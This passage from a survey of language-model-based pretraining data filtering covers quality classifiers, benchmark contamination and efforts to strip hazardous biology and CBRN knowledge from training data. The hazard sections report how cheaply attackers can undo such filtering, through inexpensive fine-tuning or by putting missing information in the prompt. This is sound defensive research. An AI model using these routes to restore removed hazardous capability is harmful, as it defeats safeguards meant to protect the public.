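| Drop, then delete useless lines | 39.1 | 97 |
| Drop, then run all three tools on the rest | 39.6 | 1,236 |
| DataOrchestra | 40.0 | 782 |

Choosing tools for each chunk worked better than running all of them and took 37 percent less compute. But just dropping bad chunks gave more than half of DataOrchestra's improvement with 7 percent of its compute. Training one of these small models on its 20 billion tokens takes only about 60 units of compute, so the full method is worth the compute only for text that will train much larger models or many models.

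### Why a high agreement rate can mislead

Developers often judge a copy by how often it agrees with the model it imitates. In *MoganBert-TR*, Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026) had a language model grade about 6,000 Turkish documents and trained a mid-sized transformer on the grades. They then trained a fastText classifier on about 480,000 of the transformer's keep-or-discard decisions. The classifier agreed with the transformer on 94.4 percent of new documents and processed 8,880 documents per second, compared with 96.5 for the transformer.

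Whether 94.4 percent is good depends on how many documents the imitated model keeps. Out of 1,000 documents, that rate means 56 disagreements. Suppose half of them are good documents that the copy discards, and half are bad ones that it keeps:

| Documents the imitated model keeps | Agreement from discarding everything | Precision and recall of a copy with 94.4% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 50% | 94% |
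| 100 of 1,000 | 90% | 72% |
| 30 of 1,000 | 97% | 7% |

In the last row, the copy finds 2 of the 30 documents it should keep, and a program that discarded everything would have a higher agreement rate. Conversely, Kong and colleagues' smallest Llama kept nearly everything, so a program that always answered yes would have matched 98 percent of its answers.

Yılmaz and colleagues do not report the keep share for their test documents. Their whole pipeline accepted between 29 and 55 percent of documents, depending on the month, so the first two rows fit their case better than the last. The rate also measures agreement with the transformer, which gave the same grade as the language model only 70.7 percent of the time.

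Precision, recall and balanced accuracy are better measures, but they can also miss important differences between classifiers. The two classifiers in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* had similar test scores but ranked documents very differently, especially those the larger one rated above 0.8.

### What a copy loses

A copy learns only from the examples in its sample. If a certain kind of page occurs once in 100,000, a random sample of 500,000 contains about five, which is too few to learn from. An instructed filter needs no examples if its instruction describes that kind of page. Active learning helps only when the half-trained copy is already unsure about these pages. If the copy confidently misclassifies them, the large model never labels them.

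Many copies also read less of each document than the model that labeled it, so they can miss a refutation late in an article.

Mistakes in the labels can also carry over to a classifier trained on them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) trained a small classifier on Claude Sonnet 4's labels for 128,000 documents, and the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.94. In the same study, classifiers that judge single tokens generalized well from low-quality labels, but those that judge whole documents did not.

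Every change to the instruction requires new labels, a new copy and another pass over the collection. In the opening example, the labels would take 7 × 10¹⁹ operations and the second pass 3 × 10²¹, still far less than having the 7-billion-parameter filter read everything again. A developer who stored an embedding of every page during the first pass could avoid most of this computation, because a classifier like FineWeb-Edu's needs only new weights to apply to the same embeddings.

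## Do models trained on the selected text perform better?

Models trained on the selected text usually perform better, at least on multiple-choice tests and as long as the filter leaves enough text. To test this, researchers normally filter one pool of raw text in different ways and train a new model on each result, with the same design, settings and number of tokens. If the models' scores differ by more than they would between repeated runs, the filters caused the difference.

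The number of tokens affects which filter wins, because a strict filter can leave less text than a training run needs. The model then goes through the same text more than once:

passes = training tokens / (share kept × unique tokens in the pool)

A filter that keeps 10 percent of a pool of 10 trillion unique tokens leaves 1 trillion. An experiment that trains on 100 billion tokens can use a tenth of those without repeating any, while a full-scale run of 15 trillion tokens has to go through all of them 15 times. Most experiments are small, so they tend to make strict filters look better than they would in a long run.

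### DCLM's contest

*DataComp-LM*, the study behind DCLM-Baseline, turned the standard test into an open contest. It supplies a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, fixed training recipes for several model sizes, and 53 tests for the trained models. Contestants change only the data. Datasets that did well with small models mostly did well with larger ones, so experiments on small models are a reasonable guide to which data will work at larger sizes.

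Its developers also used this setup to compare filters. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on about 29 billion tokens each, and averaged the scores on 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing:

| Filter | What a high score means | Average |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | The page resembles a well-answered question | 30.2 |
| Top-k logits | A language model is confident about each next token | 29.2 |
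| Perplexity | A language model predicts the page well | 29.0 |
| Ask-LLM | A language model is likely to answer "yes" when asked if the page is useful | 28.6 |
| No quality filter | – | 27.5 |

Ask-LLM, the only instructed filter in the table, improved the average by 1.1 points, while the fastText classifier improved it by 2.7 points and needs a tiny fraction of the computing time.

The classifier's training examples probably explain much of its success, since they were mostly questions with good answers and many of the 22 tasks also consist of questions. Larger models scored 5.3 points lower when Wikipedia articles replaced these examples, a drop about twice the full range of scores in the table.

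Ask-LLM also depended on a weak judge, a 7-billion-parameter model with a loosely worded instruction. Kong and colleagues' Llama model of that size approved nearly every page. The comparison shows that a word-counting classifier trained on well-chosen examples can beat a small language model with a mediocre instruction, but not that instructed filters are worse in general. Sachdeva and colleagues had much better results with Ask-LLM on a different collection.

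### Strict filters and long training runs

In the contest, stricter filtering produced better models. The average score of 7-billion-parameter models rose from 38.7 when the filter kept the top 20 percent of documents to 39.8 at 15 percent and 41.0 at 10 percent. These models trained on less than 1 percent as much text as Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained on 15 trillion tokens.

Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC*, a study from the chip company NVIDIA, argue that filters this strict are a poor choice for such long runs. DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu both discard about 90 percent of the text, and about 80 percent of what remains consists of near-duplicates. The last column shows how often a model would go through each collection's unique text in a run that took 7.2 trillion tokens from it:

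| Collection | Total tokens | Unique tokens from the web | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 36 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 7 |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 1.6 |

Su and colleagues cite earlier research that found the benefit of repeating text starts to shrink after about four passes. Nemotron-CC also contains 1.9 trillion tokens that a language model wrote by rephrasing web pages, so a model trained on the whole collection would repeat text even less.

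Su and colleagues combined several classifiers to keep more text without lowering the standard. They had noticed that FineWeb-Edu's classifier and DCLM's give high ratings to very different pages. On one Common Crawl release, 11.4 million documents were rated high quality by at least one of the two, but only 10 percent of those were rated high quality by both. A strict filter therefore discards many pages that another good filter would keep.

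Their combination uses three classifiers. Two are distilled classifiers, trained on the grades that two different language models gave to the same 460,000 pages, and the third is DCLM's fastText classifier. Each one sorts the collection into 20 bands of equal size, numbered from 0 to 19, and a document keeps the highest band that any of them gave it. If the three classifiers' choices were independent, 14 percent of documents (1 − 0.95³) would reach the top band. That band held 12.6 percent of the tokens, which suggests that the classifiers' choices overlap little.

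They tested the combination by training 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, using the text that each classifier rated as high quality:

| Classifier | Share rated high quality | Average of nine tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu's | 8% | 59.0 | 55.4 |
| DCLM's | 11% | 58.4 | 56.0 |
| Trained on Mistral's grades | 9% | 58.1 | 53.2 |
| Trained on Nemotron's grades | 14% | 58.0 | 54.9 |
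| Combination | 25% | 59.4 | 56.4 |

The combination's lead in the average depends on a single test. On Social IQA, which has three answer choices, the model trained with DCLM's classifier scored 33.9, about what guessing would give. Without that test, that model would average 61.5 and the combination's 61.1. The combination's advantage is therefore that it finds more than twice as much text without making the trained model noticeably worse.

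Fixed rules also wasted data by removing 18 percent of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated as high quality. When Su and colleagues applied the rules only to lower-rated text, the MMLU score rose from 54.1 to 57.5 and the average on other tests hardly changed.

The main comparison used 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens, 73 percent of them from the dataset being tested. The full Nemotron-CC has four times as much unique text as DCLM-Baseline, and the model trained on it scored about the same on MMLU (53.0 versus 53.4). The model trained on a smaller, high-quality version of Nemotron-CC scored 59.0, but nearly half of that version consists of machine-written questions and answers, so filtering explains only part of the gain.

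They also trained a model of the same size for 15 trillion tokens. It scored 70.3 on MMLU, against 65.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, and averaged 64.7 across ten tests, against Llama's 64.2. Meta trained Llama on different data with a different recipe, so this is weak evidence about the filter. Training a second model on DCLM-Baseline for the same number of tokens would have been a direct test.

### One specification for extraction and filtering

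Before a conventional filter can judge a web page, a program has to extract the text from the page's HTML code. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) uses a language model for both steps. In this method, called GC-LLM, the model receives the raw HTML and a written specification of useful training data, then either turns the page into training text or discards it.

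GC-LLM produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's method and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's from the same pool of Common Crawl pages. To compare the three collections, Liang trained models of 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters on them and tested the models on two sets of evaluations. The models trained on GC-LLM's text had lower (better) bits per byte than those trained on either of the other collections, by up to 12.9 percent.

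To make it practical to filter the whole web, Liang distilled GC-LLM into GC-Cascade, a cascade of three small models: a fastText classifier, a 26-million-parameter transformer, and a 68-million-parameter BERT model, which is a transformer designed to analyze text rather than write it. Training the two larger language models on the cascade's output lowered their best bits per byte by a further 5.3 to 9.1 percent. A distilled model does not normally outperform the original. One possible reason for the improvement is that the cascade needs less compute and can process many more pages, which gives the models trained on its output more fresh text.

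The cascade agreed with GC-LLM on 94.6 percent of decisions to keep or discard a page. If DCLM-Baseline retains about 1 percent of Common Crawl, as Mohri and colleagues estimate, GC-LLM might keep around 13 percent. If the cascade also wrongly kept as many pages as it wrongly discarded, its precision and recall would then both be about 80 percent. The 13 and 80 percent figures are rough because the 1 percent estimate comes from a different study.

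Liang used the cascade to build Atlantic-CC, a collection of 17.1 trillion tokens, and released the code and models. It is more than twice the size of Nemotron-CC and large enough to train a model on as many tokens as Llama 3.1 used without repeating the collection.

GC-LLM changes the extraction as well as the filtering, so the improvement does not come from filtering alone. Extraction can have a large effect. In the DCLM experiments, replacing Common Crawl's plain text with the output of a better extraction program raised the 22-task average by at least 2.5 points, about as much as the best quality filter did. Su and colleagues got 28.6 percent more high-quality tokens by switching extraction programs. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reports differences of up to 10 percentage points on questions about tables and 3 points on programming problems.

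A researcher could isolate the effect of filtering by extracting every page with GC-LLM's method and varying only how pages are chosen. Until someone does this, the result supports written specifications for the pipeline as a whole, but it doesn't show that GC-LLM chooses pages better than DCLM's classifier.

### What a quality classifier selects

Developers commonly assume that a classifier like DCLM's works by finding web pages similar to the curated examples it learned from. If so, a model trained on a stricter selection of pages should predict the curated examples better.

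In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study from Apple, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained 350-million-parameter models on text filtered with varying strictness, using several sets of curated examples. As the filter became stricter, the models generally answered more questions correctly on ARC-Easy, the easier half of ARC's school science questions. But their predictions of the curated examples usually improved only up to a point and then got worse. For two of the sets, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

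The reason lies in what the classifier calculates. For a document x, an ideal classifier of this kind outputs

score(x) = p_curated(x) / (p_curated(x) + p_web(x))

where the two probabilities describe how common such a document is among the curated examples and on the web. Suppose news articles make up 10 percent of the curated set and 8 percent of the web pool, while worked exercises make up 2 percent of the curated set and 0.1 percent of the pool. News articles score 0.10 / 0.18, or 0.56, and exercises score 0.020 / 0.021, or 0.95. A strict threshold would keep the exercises and discard the news, even though the curated set has five times as much news. The classifier therefore selects text that is unusual on the web, and much of what is usual on the web is junk.

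This bias helped. Nait Saada and colleagues also tried selecting web text to match the whole curated set. When that set was OpenOrca, a collection of machine-written answers to instructions, the resulting models predicted it better but did worse on ARC-Easy.

They also used the OpenOrca classifier to select the top 20 percent of a web collection, then treated this selection as a new curated set and trained a second classifier on it. A model trained on the second classifier's top 1 percent reached 53.8 percent accuracy, against 50.1 percent for a model trained directly on the new curated set. They take this as evidence that filtered text can be better than curated text. But the curated set was mildly filtered web text, so the result is weaker evidence about carefully edited sources such as books.

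#### A stricter definition of quality

The Apple study proposes its own test of whether one collection is cleaner than another. A clean collection passes if a model trained on it predicts the dirty collection at least as well as a model trained on the dirty collection itself:

loss(trained on clean, tested on dirty) ≤ loss(trained on dirty, tested on dirty)

With perfect training, a model trained on clean text could at best tie with one trained on noisier text at predicting the noisier text, since the best preparation for predicting a kind of text is training on it. But real training is imperfect, and clean text can be easier to learn from. The researchers tested this by scrambling the words in some documents. Models trained on less scrambled collections were mostly better at predicting the more scrambled collections.

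Web text ranked by a quality classifier did not show this pattern. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that classifier-based filtering only brings training data closer to what the benchmarks measure. But their criterion is demanding. A developer may reasonably prefer textbooks to football forums even if textbooks don't help a model predict football forums. The result rules out a single scale on which higher-scoring text is better for every purpose, but the selected text can still be better for the developer's purpose.

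The study's explanation also only partly applies to instructed filters. A classifier trained on a language model's grades learns to reproduce those grades without having to contrast curated text with the rest of the web. It could still favor text that resembles benchmarks, but that is a separate question.

### Filters that favor text like the benchmarks

A filter can raise a benchmark score by keeping pages that resemble the test questions or pages that contain them. The second is a form of contamination, the presence of test material in the training data. Both can make a filter look more generally useful than it is.

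In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe French and English models from the French research institute Inria. They deliberately avoided filtering for educational value. Instead, they had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality, using criteria such as accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness. They then trained a small classifier on the labels.

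In a trial, models with 1.5 billion parameters scored about as well on five tests when trained on the classifier's top 10 percent of English web text as when trained on FineWeb-Edu. The finished models, which had up to 24 billion parameters and trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, scored below most comparable models on benchmarks. But when a language model judged passages the models had written, the version trained mostly on filtered text tended to beat its competitors in both languages.

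This contrast suggests that benchmark scores don't fully measure the quality of a model's writing. The comparison wasn't controlled, since the rival models differed in much more than their filters. Godey and colleagues list several other possible causes of the low scores, including their training software and the timing of changes to the data, but they doubt that these mattered much.

They also searched the training data of two open models for exact copies of MMLU questions. They found 1 percent of the questions in the data for OLMo-1 and 24 percent in the data for its successor, OLMo-2, which was trained partly on DCLM-Baseline. One source was an educational website that had published many of the electrical engineering questions with answers and explanations. Some quality classifiers gave leaked test items very high scores, which is unsurprising because such classifiers favor text like questions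 with clear explanations.

It is harder to tell how much the leaks raised the scores. OLMo-2-7B scored 6.2 points higher on the questions found in its training data than on the rest, but Mistral-7B and EuroLLM-9B also scored higher on those questions, by 5.4 and 6.4 points. The leaked questions may be easier, or the other two models may have trained on them too. Some matches are also meaningless, because a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" could appear anywhere.

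DCLM's developers had checked for leaks themselves. Su and colleagues point out that removing suspected MMLU material from the collection slightly raised the trained model's MMLU score, and that models trained on FineWeb score lower than those trained on DCLM-Baseline, even though FineWeb contains more leaked MMLU questions. Leaks are therefore unlikely to explain DCLM's lead.

There is stronger evidence that the selected text helps because it resembles the benchmarks. Godey and colleagues cite later work by Wettig and others that traces much of FineWeb-Edu's advantage to its subjects, which closely match those of the benchmarks. In the Apple study, the best examples for raising ARC-Easy scores were ARC-Easy questions themselves. Penedo and colleagues found that training on FineWeb-Edu improved exam scores but made the model worse at predicting ordinary web pages. Better exam scores from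 an educational filter are a poor guide to how well the model will write a story or follow an informal conversation.

### Lasting gains and head starts

Filtering might let a model perform better than it otherwise could, or only let it reach the same performance sooner. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese retailer JD.com and the University of Oxford, calls the first effect advancement and the second acceleration. Distinguishing them requires experiments with more than one token budget.

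The researchers argue that filtering can improve a model only if the unfiltered text differs from the target, meaning what the developer wants the model to be good at. If the two are the same and data is unlimited, training on the unfiltered text already minimizes the loss on the target, so no selection can do better. If they differ, a filter may be able to bring the training text closer to the target. The researchers prove the first of these two points and illustrate both with a simple mathematical model of learning.

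They then trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, further on mathematical web text. Some versions used the whole 5-billion-token collection and others used a selection of 3 billion tokens. RHO-1 and BLADE are methods that choose text with the help of sample data from the target. The scores are averages on eight mathematics tests:

| Training text | Target: more of the same web text | Target: mathematics problems with worked solutions |
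|---|---|---|
| Everything | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Random selection | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Selected by RHO-1 | 14.5 | 27.1 |
| Selected by BLADE | 17.5 | 31.3 |

The methods and the collection were the same in both columns. Only the target changed, and with it the benefit of selection.

Developers can estimate the size of this mismatch before building a filter. They train one model on unfiltered text and compare it with a reference model that has not trained on that text:

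Δ = |(T₁ − U₁) − (T₀ − U₀)|

Here T is the loss on the target and U the loss on the unfiltered text, with 1 for the trained model and 0 for the reference. Training on everything lowered the loss on the web text by 0.27, from 1.97 to 1.70, and the loss on the worked problems by 0.12, from 1.26 to 1.14, a difference of 0.15. The researchers measured Δ halfway through training and got 0.158. For the other target, which was itself web text, Δ was only 0.016. When the researchers blended the two targets in different proportions, BLADE's advantage grew steadily with Δ, from 0.3 points to 14.1.

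Researchers saw acceleration in a related experiment that varied the shares of seven kinds of text, such as code and books, in the training data of 160-million-parameter models. When the target gave every kind equal weight, the model trained with the RegMix method had a perplexity 3.5 points lower than the one trained on an equal mixture partway through training, but the equal mixture had caught up by the end.

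These training runs were small, so the claim that some gains would last indefinitely rests on the theory. A Δ near zero also doesn't rule out a mismatch, because two different collections can produce similar losses. But the distinction helps to reconcile earlier results. *Advancement or Acceleration?* classes DCLM's filter as one that moves training data towards a target, which could produce lasting gains on tests that differ from typical web text. In that case, the filter works partly by selecting text that resembles the benchmarks, and whether this is a flaw depends on how well the benchmarks represent what the developer wants. Mohri and colleagues' finding that unfiltered text eventually produces better models looks more like acceleration, though their small samples also meant that filtered text ran out sooner.

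### Learning how often to use each kind of text

If a quality score doesn't reliably show how useful a text is, a developer can measure its usefulness directly. Su and colleagues did this on a small scale. For each of their 20 bands, they started from the same partly trained 8-billion-parameter model and trained it further on data that included extra text from that band. They then grouped the bands into five quality levels according to the models' test scores.

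Marin, the open project that Held describes, uses a more elaborate version in its pipeline, Datakit. The pipeline starts with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens. It removes duplicates and any document that shares a 13-word sequence with a benchmark answer. An embedding model then assigns each remaining document to one of 40 topics, and a quality classifier places it in one of five bands, giving 200 buckets in total. The thresholds between the bands differ for code, prose and mathematics because each has different standards of quality.

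The quality bands don't determine what to discard. Instead, the Marin team trained just over 1,000 small models, each with a different mixture of the buckets, and tested them on benchmarks. It then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the benchmark results from the share of each bucket:

predicted score = f(w₁, w₂, …, w₂₀₀), where w₁ + w₂ + … + w₂₀₀ = 1

The team used this formula to choose the mixture for its large model. A bucket of excellent text can appear many times in training, while a mediocre one appears less often. Held thinks some low-quality text is worth keeping because much of the text a model encounters in use will be messy.

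This method can correct a misleading quality score. For example, training small models can show that the second-best band of medical text is more useful than the best one. But a thousand runs provide only about five results for each bucket, and the effect of one bucket may depend on the others. There are 19,900 possible pairs, too many to measure separately, so the formula must assume some regularity. The best mixture for a small model may also be wrong for a large one, especially if a long run repeats the favored buckets many times. Removing exact benchmark answers prevents some leaks, but the regression still favors whatever kind of text raises benchmark scores.

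## Does filtering by a language model keep hazardous knowledge out?

Filtering can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of a hazardous subject and make that subject slow to relearn. It doesn't stop the model from using hazardous information that a user or a search tool supplies. In most of the experiments, language models only wrote keyword lists or labeled examples, and a simpler program decided what to remove. When Anthropic used a large language model with written instructions to help decide, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

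### Anthropic's comparison of filters

Chen and colleagues compared five kinds of filter for CBRN content:

| Filter | How it judges a document | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies a written constitution | Very high |
| Loss-based | Compares how well a general model and one specialized in harmful text predict the document | Very high |
| Fine-tuned | A small language model applies what it learned from labeled examples | Much lower |
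| fastText | Adds up the weights of words and word pairs | Orders of magnitude lower again |
| Name matching | Measures how densely names from a list of CBRN terms occur | Lowest |

No labeled documents were available for testing these filters, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A version of the same model that doesn't refuse requests produced harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. The prompted filter had the highest F1 score on these documents, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned filter with 0.94.

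This test probably overstated the prompted filter's performance, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was judging text that it or a closely related model had written. Every harmful document answered a hazardous question directly, whereas a web page may contain two hazardous sentences in a long article about something else. Harmful documents were also far more common in the test than on the web, which raises any filter's measured precision.

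Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training collection, so Chen and colleagues ran the small fine-tuned model on all of it instead. They also tried combining the fine-tuned model with either name matching or the prompted Claude. They filtered real training data with only these three versions, so the study doesn't show how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fastText or the loss-based method would have worked alone.

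They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Both models in a pair trained on the same number of documents, because the researchers drew the filtered set from a larger pool.

Adding name matching didn't consistently help, perhaps because the fine-tuned model already caught most documents with the listed names. Adding the prompted Claude made the filter worse, even though the prompted filter had performed best in the earlier test. The CBRN score of the model trained on the filtered data rose slightly instead of falling.

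Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that real web pages differ from the machine-written test documents, so a filter can do well on the test and badly on the web. The other is that harm in this field is too nuanced to specify in a prompt, while a fine-tuned model can learn the distinctions from labeled examples. Both could be true, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. Scoring the two filters on a few hundred real pages labeled by experts would help. The researchers checked samples of flagged text and found that they matched the intended category, but this can't show what the filters missed.

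The way the filters were combined may also matter. If Claude rechecked only the documents that the small model had flagged in this "two-step classifier", it could only put text back into the training set, so a weaker effect would be unsurprising. That wouldn't explain an increase, which may be partly noise.

#### What a 33 percent reduction means

The fine-tuned filter alone gave the best result. At the threshold that Chen and colleagues selected, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, and the researchers counted only the accuracy above that level:

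(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model's advantage over guessing was 33 percent smaller than the unfiltered model's. Without the correction for guessing, its accuracy was 2.9 percentage points lower, a drop of about 9 percent.

The correction for guessing is reasonable. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives 11.6 percent for the unfiltered model and 7.7 percent for the filtered one. The unfiltered model therefore knew little to begin with, and reducing that by a third is weak evidence about what filtering would do to a model that could answer most of the questions.

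The estimate is also imprecise. Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points for each accuracy score. If these margins are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 44 percent. They also chose the threshold after comparing several, which may have made the result look slightly better than it would in a new experiment.

Filtering did not significantly reduce performance on prose, code, general MMLU questions, or harmless chemistry and biology. The mathematics results were noisy, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others. Chen and colleagues left open whether someone could restore the lost knowledge by training the model further or by putting the information in its prompt.

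### Keyword lists and resistance to further training

O'Brien and colleagues tested both in *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They targeted the biology knowledge that WMDP measures.

Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of about 6,000 terms. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extracted the terms from 24,453 scientific papers that WMDP's developers had collected as examples of the unwanted knowledge. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90 percent of the total, pass without further checks. In the second stage, a small transformer classifier checks the remaining documents and lets through those that only resemble the unwanted material. The classifier was trained on 198,184 documents, including papers labeled by experts and general text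 labeled by a language model.

O'Brien and colleagues say they did not use a large language model in the main filtering run because they did not find one necessary. Filtering more than 400 million documents took a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, and the classifier used less than 1 percent of the compute needed to train one of the models.

They used the filter in two strengths. Training had a main stage of 500 billion tokens and a final stage of 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional text:

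| Version | Main stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | Term list alone, 8.42% of documents removed | Term list alone, 9.36% removed |
| Weak filter | Term list alone, 8.42% removed | Term list and classifier, 4.96% removed |

The classifier therefore decided what to remove only in the final stage of the weak version. Elsewhere, the filter removed any document with at least two listed terms, even if it was harmless. To keep the amount of science in the training data roughly constant, the researchers replaced removed documents with ones the classifier had cleared despite their listed terms.

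#### Results on WMDP

The trained models had 6.9 billion parameters. The unfiltered one scored about 50 percent on WMDP's biology questions, only slightly better than the 46 percent achieved by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two harder versions of the test. The first kept only the 868 questions that other models had failed to guess from the answer options alone. The second used 1,076 questions with the options hidden and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer.

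When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model, as intended, but above models treated with circuit breaking, which is applied after training and scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. General knowledge hardly changed, although the strong filter slightly lowered the MMLU score. Given how much harmless text the term list had removed, O'Brien and colleagues concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

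#### Undoing the filter

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the 24,453 papers to see how easily someone could restore the removed knowledge. After 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, the filtered models had improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking failed after a small fraction of that training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text made it fail, though the same text had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores.

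Filtering outlasts circuit breaking, but it is still inexpensive to undo. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in computing time. The filtered models had not fully caught up by the end of the run, so complete recovery might cost somewhat more, but hardly enough to deter anyone. Recovery can also take far fewer than 300 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models caught up on medical text after about 100,000.

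O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect finding the right text to be the hard part. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and an attacker would need expertise to assemble material that is dangerous, not just related to a dangerous subject. It is still unclear how much a carefully chosen dataset improves such an attack.

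That obstacle largely disappears where the text is public. In a study involving the UK AI Security Institute, Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. They identified the proteins by taxonomic labels rather than with a language model. The models did worse on viral proteins, but fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time.

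#### Information in the prompt

An attacker may not need to train the model if they can put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of the WMDP papers. Without the summaries, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the relevant summary in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model, because they could still read and reason about the subject.

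Circuit breaking worked better here because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. Combining it with filtering made the models more resistant to several attacks than either method alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on false biology, hoping that false information would be harder to correct than missing information would be to add. They had Claude rewrite the WMDP papers with errors, some subtle and some glaring. Adding these documents gave no convincing benefit, and fine-tuning models trained on filtered data on them often raised the models' WMDP scores. The researchers suspect that exposure to the subject, even through false text, was enough to help the models exploit hints in the questions.

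### Filtering single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, researchers removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a harmless article with one hazardous paragraph could stay in the training data without that paragraph. They could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They tried to make models ignorant of medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology and everything else.

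The researchers tried two ways of removing a token. In loss masking, the model still receives the token as context but is not trained to predict it. Full removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never receives it.

#### How the tokens get their labels

Prompting a language model about every token would be slow, so the study used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to a particular theme. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a short description of each of about 16,000 features, and Claude Sonnet 4 classified the descriptions as medical or not. After the researchers discarded poorly described features, 600 medical ones remained.

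A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. Neighboring tokens had to activate only one, and only weakly, so that a phrase such as "insert the catheter" would get a single label. A classifier with 224 million parameters then learned to reproduce the labels and reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web text. The language models' judgment affected the token labels through the feature descriptions, but the small classifier, not Claude, processed the whole collection.

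#### A 7,000-fold slowdown

The researchers trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect of filtering in compute. For each filtered model, they estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with full token removal. The models were trained with a standard recipe in which compute grows with roughly the square of model size, so a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model about 84 times smaller, with some 20 million parameters. The smallest model trained had 61 million, so the exact multiple seems to depend on extrapolating beyond the data.

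Other tests support the general finding. The largest models scored close to chance on two medical exams with either kind of filtering. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably drop, except that token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. The slowdown also grew with model size, which suggests filtering could matter more for larger models.

Token filtering was also harder to undo than unlearning. At the largest size, a model trained with full token removal needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with the unfiltered model as one treated with a standard unlearning method. A model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many as the unlearned model. That 1.5-fold gap is much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found, though the two studies differed in their models, subject matter and unlearning methods.

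#### Wrong labels

The researchers deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels and trained models on the resulting data. Adding a few errors made filtering much less effective when there were few to begin with, but made less difference when there were already many. This fits the idea that a model can learn a subject from the small amount of text that a filter misses.

A developer with a mediocre classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text. An aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text and much of the rest, but a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. In tests with models of up to 521 million parameters, removing more tokens gave a better balance between losing medical ability and keeping general ability as the models grew. Removing more tokens also made every model somewhat worse at everything, so a developer with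 poor labels needs extra compute to make up for the loss.

Coarse labels were less of a problem than random errors. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 labeled whole sentences or documents, and every token in them received the same label. Classifiers trained on these labels still learned to identify medical tokens, and the resulting filters were only slightly worse. For subjects where no sparse autoencoder has suitable features, a developer can therefore start from the kind of label an instructed filter already gives.

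Medical knowledge is easier to filter out than weapons knowledge in one respect, because most medical text is openly about medicine, while a fact that helps with a weapon may appear in a paper on farming or industrial safety. The study acknowledges that its classifier looks for text about a subject, which isn't always the text that teaches a model the related skill. It also notes that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get through, which would reverse the favorable trend.

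### Removing knowledge and changing behavior

A developer might also filter out harmful text to make a model behave better, but removal alone can backfire. In *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), language models both scored the text and rewrote it.

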